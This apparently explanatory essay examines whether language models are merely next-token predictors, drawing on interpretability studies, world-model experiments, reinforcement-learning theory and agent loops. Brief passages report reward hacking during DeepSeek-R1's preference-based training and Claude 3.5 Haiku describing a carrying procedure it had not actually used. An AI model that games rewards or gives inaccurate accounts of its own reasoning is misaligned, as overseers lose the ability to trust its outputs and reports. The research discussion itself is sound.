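The model adds up token lengths to count the characters in the current line, and it works out the line width from earlier lines. It compares the two to estimate the space left, then combines this estimate with the length of the next word. If the word does not fit, the model predicts a line break.

The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations. A single dimension would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count would use too many dimensions. To compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve, parts of the network rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they respond most strongly when a certain number of characters remains.

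Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the model's activations. Deleting the six dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a line that had reached 42 characters, replacing the activations for that count with the average activations for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found that probing can mislead, because a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model does not store the count along a straight line.

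Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, which could have shaped this mechanism. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small network trained only to predict line breaks, in which a similar curve forms when the predictions become accurate. Before then, deleting the counting dimensions has no effect. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in several openly published models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

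A table of how often a line break follows each word would be of little use for predicting line breaks, because the same word can fall anywhere in a line. Someone could still call the network's computation statistics, since the network learned it from the frequencies of tokens in text.

### Rhymes and sums

The line-break study used circuit tracing, a method that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) had earlier applied to the same model. Researchers first train a replacement model that approximates the original but computes with "features", units that are active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features. For a given prompt, researchers then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others and draw the result as a graph, which the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls an attribution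 graph. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also had a shortcut to the answer that skipped the Texas step.

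A model writing a rhyming couplet can select candidate rhymes before it starts the second line. Researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

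Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped puzzle required a network to work backwards from a goal, and next-token training failed to teach this. Claude 3.5 Haiku does work backwards from a rhyme, at least over one line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their method misses some plans. We also cannot tell from their study whether the model learned to plan during pretraining or post-training.

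Addition is a more awkward case for both sides. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people write about addition but not how the model had computed the answer.

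The model memorised the table, as schoolchildren do, but it uses the table inside a procedure that applies to many kinds of text, so the memorisation does little to support the mechanism claim. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active where no sum appears in the text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are counted from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

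Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The replacement model is imperfect, and it does not explain how the original model selects which earlier tokens to use. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but they do not establish how that model usually works.

### A working memory for intermediate results

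In July 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that most brain processing is automatic and separate, while a small part becomes available to the whole brain for reasoning and report. The researchers asked whether language models have a similar division.

They looked for activations that dispose a model to write a certain word, either immediately or later. Let *h_ℓ,t* be the activations at layer *ℓ* and token position *t*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates

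J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

which is the average effect of a small change at layer *ℓ* on the last layer, at the same position or any later one, over 1,000 varied prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by *J_ℓ*, and converting the result into scores for the vocabulary in the usual way, gives a list of words that the model is inclined to write at some point. The averaging matters because it picks out what the activations generally lead to, whatever the model happens to write in one context.

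When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared on this list in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activations for "spider" with those for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the answer that fit the swapped-in word became the model's top prediction in 70 per cent of cases. A harder test applied the same swap, such as France for China, to several different questions about the country. Across swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

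They also found many things that these activations do not control. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In the line-break task, the character count is not on the list when the model is only wrapping text. It appears when someone asks for the count, and changing it then changes the answer.

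Finally, at each position the researchers removed the ten strongest activations of this kind, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still do most ordinary text prediction. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

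The autocomplete description is partly right, because a model can produce a good deal of fluent text without the activations that carry its multi-step reasoning. But the automatic part of its work goes beyond surface statistics, since it includes character counting.

Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly published model. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but expects the lens to miss concepts that do not match a single token and to produce false positives. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see many parallels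 with the brain. A key difference, they say, is that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, which the model largely lacks. Four researchers on AI consciousness call the case for a global workspace "not conclusive". Whoever is right about the comparison with brains, the mechanism claim is undermined if a model computes an unstated intermediate result and uses it.

### Accurate predictions from a bad map

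Other experiments have found networks that predict very well without a coherent model of their subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points. Probes also suggested that the activations encoded the taxi's current location.

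Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied. It contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Testing a game-playing program one move at a time can fail to reveal that it has no information about the board. In one variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full.

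Vafa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard. A network has recovered the rules of a system if, for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it,

L_model(s) = L_true(q)

where *L_true(q)* is the set of all legal continuations from that state and *L_model(s)* is the set that the network allows after that sequence. Two routes to the same junction should therefore permit the same onward journeys, and routes to different junctions should permit different ones. They prove that a network with perfect next-token predictions meets this standard. A network with nearly perfect predictions can miss it by a long way, and every real network is at best nearly perfect.

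Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, which it should have learned easily if it had already learned Newtonian mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas the researchers fitted to them were nonsensical laws of gravity that changed with the slice of data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

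The original task did not require the network to compute forces. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses would have been enough for accurate prediction. The changing laws are a bigger problem than the absence of Newton's, because they suggest that what the network had learned did not carry over to a related problem. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. But their test measures how a network adapts to new examples, so it cannot rule out that the network held useful information that the extra training did not use.

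### How both sets of results can hold

The two groups of researchers set different standards for a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as a representation of a world, ideally a homomorphism (a structure-preserving mapping). In Othello, updating the network's internal board after a move should give the same result as making the move and then representing the new board. Probes and interventions can show that this holds in the cases tested. Vafa and colleagues ask whether it holds everywhere and carries over to new tasks. A taxi network can therefore encode the taxi's location on most journeys and still have an incoherent map.

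They also tested Othello networks with their later method. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The networks tended instead to group boards by which next moves were legal. This is compatible with the original Othello-GPT result, since a network might compute the board to work out the legal moves and then mostly keep the moves, which are all that its training rewards.

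The training objective gives a reason to expect such patchiness. An error in the internal map raises the loss only when it changes a prediction. A network trained on efficient taxi journeys seldom has to predict what follows a wrong turn, whereas a miscounted line leads to a bad prediction every time a line ends. The training data matter too. Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million random games, predicted an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did so 5.17 per cent of the time, and its internal board was harder to decode. The championship games were fewer and also less varied, since experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety.

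The mechanism claim is therefore false as a general statement about language models, because some of their predictions come from counting, planning and multi-step inference. It may still be true of particular tasks, and a high score on a task does not show which kind of mechanism produced it. There is a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models, but a network that only has to predict the next turn in a taxi ride is far from general. The taxi and orbit networks were each trained on one narrow kind of data, so they do not show how coherent the internal models of today's largest systems are.

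### Alexander's argument about levels

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander uses the line-break study to argue that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses a training process with the thing it trains. He describes both people and AI systems as products of nested processes. The human genome cannot include things that differ from person to person, such as a native language or a mother's face, and it is too small to be worth filling with skills such as walking, so evolution produced brains that learn. AI companies likewise use learning algorithms because writing down everything a model should know would be inefficient.

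Alexander says the most powerful of these algorithms in the brain is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Its counterpart in AI is next-token prediction. Both build world models and run on strange low-level machinery, such as the twisted curve in Claude or the doughnut-shaped patterns in the brain cells that track location. He concludes that AI systems are predictors only at levels where people are too.

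This argument combines two claims. The first is that a training objective does not determine the mechanism that training produces, and the experiments support this. The second is that people and AI systems are alike at each level, which needs much more support. Alexander writes as though prediction reliably yields a world model, but the taxi networks were trained on prediction and learned an inaccurate map. He also says that, at a level above the strange mechanisms, both kinds of mind do "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one in a sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition described carrying the one, but the model had computed the sum in a different way.

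The comparison with brains also relies on the disputed theory that prediction is the main principle by which brains learn, though few neuroscientists doubt that brains make predictions. One piece of disputed evidence is that an unexpected tone in a series of identical ones produces a larger brain response. Supporters of the theory interpret this response as a prediction error. But it may be larger because the cells that responded to the repeated tone have become less responsive, while the new tone activates cells that have not.

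Another objection is that an animal that wanted only to predict its senses could sit in a dark, quiet room. Defenders answer that animals also predict being fed and warm, and act to make those predictions come true. This saves the theory by counting desires as predictions, but then calling the brain a predictor doesn't do much to distinguish it from anything else. Brains also learn from reward, and an animal's movements change what it senses next, whereas a model's predictions don't change the text used in pretraining. If predictive coding turned out to be a minor part of how brains learn, Alexander's second claim would be much weaker, but his first would be unaffected.

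Alexander admits that his comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because it sets an outer process, evolution, beside an inner one, next-token prediction. Pretraining also adjusts every weight directly, according to the loss on each token, whereas evolution never adjusts the connections in anyone's brain. Evolution selects genomes by how well whole lives turn out, and development and learning settle the details. A base model will therefore probably stay closer to its training task than a person does to reproduction. Alexander's example of a person is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. Evolution shaped the monk's brain for reproduction, but he lives in conditions far from those that shaped it. A base model that continues a document is doing exactly what its training rewarded. Even then, it can predict by counting, as the small network trained only on line breaks does.

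## Does reinforcement learning turn a predictor into something else?

The objective claim, that a system is optimised for prediction, is true of a base model by definition. The claim needs a separate test for a model trained with reinforcement learning, because that training scores whole responses, and a response can score well without resembling anything in the training text.

### Two training objectives

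Let π(x) be the probability that a model gives to a whole text *x*. Apart from the division by the number of tokens, the cross-entropy loss that pretraining lowers is then

L(π) = −E_{x∼D}[ln π(x)]

Here E stands for an average, and x∼D means that the texts come from the training data *D*.

Reinforcement learning, in its usual form for language models, raises a different quantity:

J(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

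The texts are now the model's own responses to a prompt, which is what x∼π means, and r(x) is the reward for a response. The symbol π0 stands for the starting model, of which developers keep a frozen copy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy:

KL(π‖π0) = E_{x∼π}[ln(π(x)/π0(x))]

The divergence is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely at the start. Developers choose the number β, which sets how much a given divergence reduces the reward.

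The pretraining loss pushes a model to cover the whole range of what people write. In reinforcement learning, the reward term doesn't penalise a model for leaving out responses that score lower than others. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarisation and story generation, where models trained for reward wrote less fluent and less varied text.

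### Where the reward comes from

The reward is the number that training raises, and it can differ from what anybody wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a network's estimate of which response a person would prefer. People also disagree about which response is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68 and 72 per cent of the time. When answers can be checked, there is no need to estimate a preference, but a program that checks only the final answer also rewards a response that reached the correct answer by bad reasoning.

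DeepSeek used both kinds of reward and described them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without showing it any worked examples in between. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave each response a score for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Training then compared each response with the other responses to the same question:

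A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct, each correct response gets an advantage *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

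Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew much longer and began to include checks and second attempts.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning followed, then more fine-tuning, partly on selected outputs, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score came from a network trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. The preferences in that data were themselves the output of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which had picked the better response in each pair. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last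 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without the quality they are meant to measure.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not reward it for matching a reference text. R1's fine-tuning did, but some of that text was model output that DeepSeek had selected for quality. The claim that the training objective is to predict text is therefore true of the base model but not of the training that turned it into R1-Zero.

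### Reinforcement learning as updating a predictor

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty is closer to prediction than it looks. Their result follows from rearranging the objective. Written as sums over all possible responses, it is

J(π) = Σ_x π(x) r(x) − β Σ_x π(x) ln(π(x)/π0(x))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ_x π(x) ln( π(x) / [π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)] )

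The terms in square brackets need not add up to 1 over all responses. Let *Z* be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Replacing the square brackets with Z·π*(x) turns the objective into

J(π) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best possible model is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the argument is mathematically the one behind variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian calculations.

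In Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the formula for π*, the starting model supplies the earlier probability, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence. The match is exact if, for example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. Then π* is the distribution of the starting model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. You could get the same distribution without further training by sampling from the starting model and throwing away the offensive texts.

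Suppose a starting model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Only the third earns a reward, of 1, and β is 0.2. The third answer's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, which gives 7.42. The other two are multiplied by exp(0), which is 1. Dividing all three by their sum, 8.37, gives their probabilities under π*, about 0.08, 0.03 and 0.89. The first answer is still 2.8 times as likely as the second, because neither earns a reward. A model that always gave the third answer would earn more reward, but its reward minus the penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.42 for π*.

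If the third answer had started with a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero. Real models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but training has a similar limit because a model learns only from responses it produces. With 16 attempts at a question, it will almost never produce an answer whose probability is one in a billion, however large the reward.

The size of β determines how much of the starting model survives. In the example, the third answer would rise only to 0.13 if β were 1, but to 0.999 if β were 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, while a very weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as certain. R1-Zero's β was 0.001. Because DeepSeek rescaled the rewards, this number is not directly comparable with the one in the example, but a penalty this weak hardly ties the optimum to the starting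 model at all. DeepSeek also replaced π0 with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If each of these periods reached its optimum, the rewards would add up, and after *n* periods the model would be

π_n(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(n·r(x)/β)

so the influence of the original predictor would shrink with every replacement.

With a small enough β, calling the result an updated predictor explains very little. Any model π that gives every response some probability can be written as an update of any other such model π0, by setting r(x) = β ln(π(x)/π0(x)). The Bayesian reading is informative only when the reward and β are fixed beforehand and β is large enough for the starting probabilities to matter.

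Korbak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximising reward without a divergence penalty ruins a model, while some methods other than reinforcement learning reduce divergence and work well, so the penalty must account for the success. Later experiments undermine the first premise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed the penalty, and their model's accuracy on its training problems still rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. Collapse may do less harm when answers can be checked, because many different texts lead to the right answer and the developer wants the model to concentrate on those. Developers can also stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little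 difference compared with stopping once the model has diverged by a certain amount.

### Can the trained model do anything new?

If training only raises the probability of responses that the base model could already produce, the finished model's abilities all come from prediction, even though its objective does not. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

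1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first.

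Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. In programming, a guess is unlikely to count because an answer has to pass a set of tests. In mathematics, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

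The experiments also tested distillation, in which a model learns to predict responses written by a stronger model. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, more training on prediction extended the range of problems a model could solve when reinforcement learning did not, but only because a stronger model was available to write the responses.

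If reinforcement learning mostly favours responses that the base model already finds likely, better sampling might achieve the same effect without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample responses in proportion to π0(x)^α, with α = 4. This is the formula for π* with the base model's log-probability as the reward and β = 1/3, so the method uses no information about which answers are correct.

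Karan and Du's method sharpens the probabilities of complete responses, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose that a model can begin with A, which leads to one response with a probability of 0.40, or with B, which leads to two responses with probabilities of 0.30 each. Low-temperature sampling favours B, because its total probability is 0.60. Karan and Du's method raises the probability of each response to the fourth power before adding them. It favours A, which leads to the most likely response, because 0.40⁴ is greater than 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴. Calculating this for every possible response would be impossible, so their program writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and accepts or rejects each new version according to its probability under the base model. They estimate that this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary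 sampling.

On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 74.8 with Karan and Du's method and 78.5 after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0, so most of the method's gain over ordinary sampling did not require the new method. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, Karan and Du's method did slightly better than the trained model.

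*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), however, tested the same sampling method on harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. For two Qwen3 base models, the method did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token, while reinforcement learning produced much higher scores. A better sampler might narrow the gap. A follow-up to Karan and Du's work, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), reports improved results from a sampler that rewrites drafts from the points where the next token is most uncertain. So far, though, sharpening a base model's probabilities has not matched reinforcement learning on hard mathematics.

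Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt.

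The best-known statement of the opposing view is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues on unusually long training runs. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL as claiming that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains came on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters.

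*RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a clearer case, on a family of synthetic puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. The starting model did not fully solve any of them in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 such puzzles, it solved the whole family. Sampling luck is a poor explanation for so large a change. The starting model had already been through post-training, and the new skill is narrow, but the case contradicts the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could do before.

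*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how an average can hide a gain like this. It followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that a noticeable share became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 score can stay level or fall despite new successes. The paper describes the first group as problems the base model "cannot reach at all", which is too strong. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts without any training.

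*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes individual steps more reliable, which lets a model complete longer solutions. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, and 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 90 per cent per step, the chance rises to 12 per cent. The model could already perform every step before this training, but in practice it could not have produced the whole solution. Yue and colleagues could therefore call the improvement better use of existing ability, while their opponents could call it a new ability.

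Evidence from inside the networks is more limited. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear role at the end. It presents them as behaviours that reinforcement learning built from scratch, but a feature can also gain a role because training has made more use of something the network already contained.

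Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the training runs they studied, which used openly published models of modest size and mostly short problems with a single answer. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report which problems a model loses the ability to solve, as well as its final score. Ordinary reinforcement learning is best at making known solutions reliable, which the paper recommends treating as a separate goal from preserving rare solutions and from discovering new ones.

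### The loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the answers it considers 70 per cent likely are correct 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, as the earlier example of rain and snow showed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The two matched closely in the base model, and post-training made the match considerably worse.

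A reward for correct answers can make a model overconfident even when it works as intended. Suppose a model faces 100 questions it cannot tell apart, and the answer to 70 of them is "yes". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Answering at random with that probability makes it right 58 per cent of the time, while always saying "yes" makes it right 70 per cent of the time. Reward therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, although "yes" is still correct only 70 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2 for moving away from the original probabilities, the optimum is about 0.95, which is still far too confident.

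More recent studies measure how varied a model's responses are, which is related to calibration but distinct from it. When Zhang and colleagues collected 16 responses to each AIME problem from Qwen3-4B, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Sampling several answers from a trained model can therefore still reveal something about its uncertainty. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, which could not have happened if the model had given the same answer every time.

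Reinforcement learning need not make a model overconfident, because developers choose what to reward. Suppose a model states a probability *q* that its answer is right, and its reward is 1 − (q − y)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when *q* equals the true frequency of right answers. Developers would have to add this incentive for calibration to the reward, whereas the pretraining objective already provides it.

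### Path-finders and shifted predictions

Early in 2026 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed calling such models "path-finders" instead of next-word predictors. The term suits R1-Zero's training, in which the reward depended on the final result and the model could reach that result in any way, as long as it followed the required format. The usual objection, which Astral Codex Ten was answering, is that post-training only shifts the distribution of predictions.

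Zhang and colleagues measured how small the shift can be. They had the base version of Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 AIME problems and ran the trained version on the same text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. The average response grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

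Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The rest depended on choosing particular tokens at particular points. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5 per cent. Using the base model's most likely token at the points where the two models differed, after the same opening, gave only 14.7 per cent.

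These results partly support the objection, because at most positions the trained model and the base model still give the highest probability to the same token. They also show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance, since each changed token alters the text from which the model continues. Adler's term is limited too, because it describes only what training rewarded. A model could have earned that reward by searching for a solution or by learning habits that usually lead to one.

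Almost any training applied to a language model "only shifts the distribution", even if the only reward is for winning at chess. The objection therefore supports the interface claim but not the objective claim, because the probabilities of a model trained this way no longer estimate what a person would write next.

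## When does a system built on a predictor count as an agent?

A program can execute the tokens a model produces instead of only displaying them. The model's token probabilities then affect which actions the system takes, and those actions have effects outside the text. Companies sell such systems as agents. Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome. Whether a next-token model in a loop does this depends partly on how one defines "for their expected effect" and partly on experimental results.

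### From next token to next action

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the loop that most such systems share. Suppose a user asks for a repair to a program that fails one of its tests. The harness gives the model the request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model usually writes some reasoning and then a command in an agreed format, such as one to run the test. The harness recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the context. The result might be an error message that points to line 40. The model then runs again on the longer context and may output a command to display line 40. When an output contains no command, the loop stops and the user receives that output as the answer.

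This makes the model a policy whose actions are whole commands rather than single tokens. Let *h* be the context, *r* a piece of reasoning and *a* a command. Then

π(a | h) = Σ_r p(r | h) · p(a | h, r)

where each probability on the right is a product of next-token probabilities. If a command consists of three tokens to which the model gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for instance, its probability after that reasoning is 0.68. The tool's result *o* then joins the context, so the next action comes from π(a | h, r, a, o).

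Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that even the "reasoning" is a prediction of what is likely to follow the prompt. They also distinguish agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. The repair example is not a workflow in this sense, because nobody decided beforehand that the system would look at line 40.

But having a policy is a very weak requirement, since even a program that picks commands at random has one. The tests of agency depend on what the policy is sensitive to.

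### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The repair system easily meets this criterion, because someone who knows only that it is trying to make the test pass can predict that it will read the error message, open the file named there and run the test again after an edit. The same person could in principle predict each command from the model's weights, but would have to carry out billions of multiplications for every token.

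MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. For a given goal, they construct a family of imaginary decision-makers that pursue it with varying skill and are otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such a decision-maker takes action *d* in situation *s* with probability

p_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

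where *U* measures how well the goal is met and β is the level of skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β it is almost always the best one. The score is the accuracy with which the best-fitting member of this family predicts the real behaviour, minus the accuracy of a random guess among the *N* possible actions:

MEG = max_β E[ln p_β(d | s)] − ln(1/N)

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Let *U* be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that same 80 per cent. The average log-probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69,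 because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well.

The measure can produce large numbers for the repair system. Suppose the repair takes 20 commands, each chosen from four possibilities of which only one helps, and the system picks the helpful one 90 per cent of the time. It scores about 0.95 per command and 19 in total, out of a possible 27.7. Roughly, the observed commands are e^19 (about 180 million) times as probable if we assume the system pursues the goal as they are if we assume it chooses at random.

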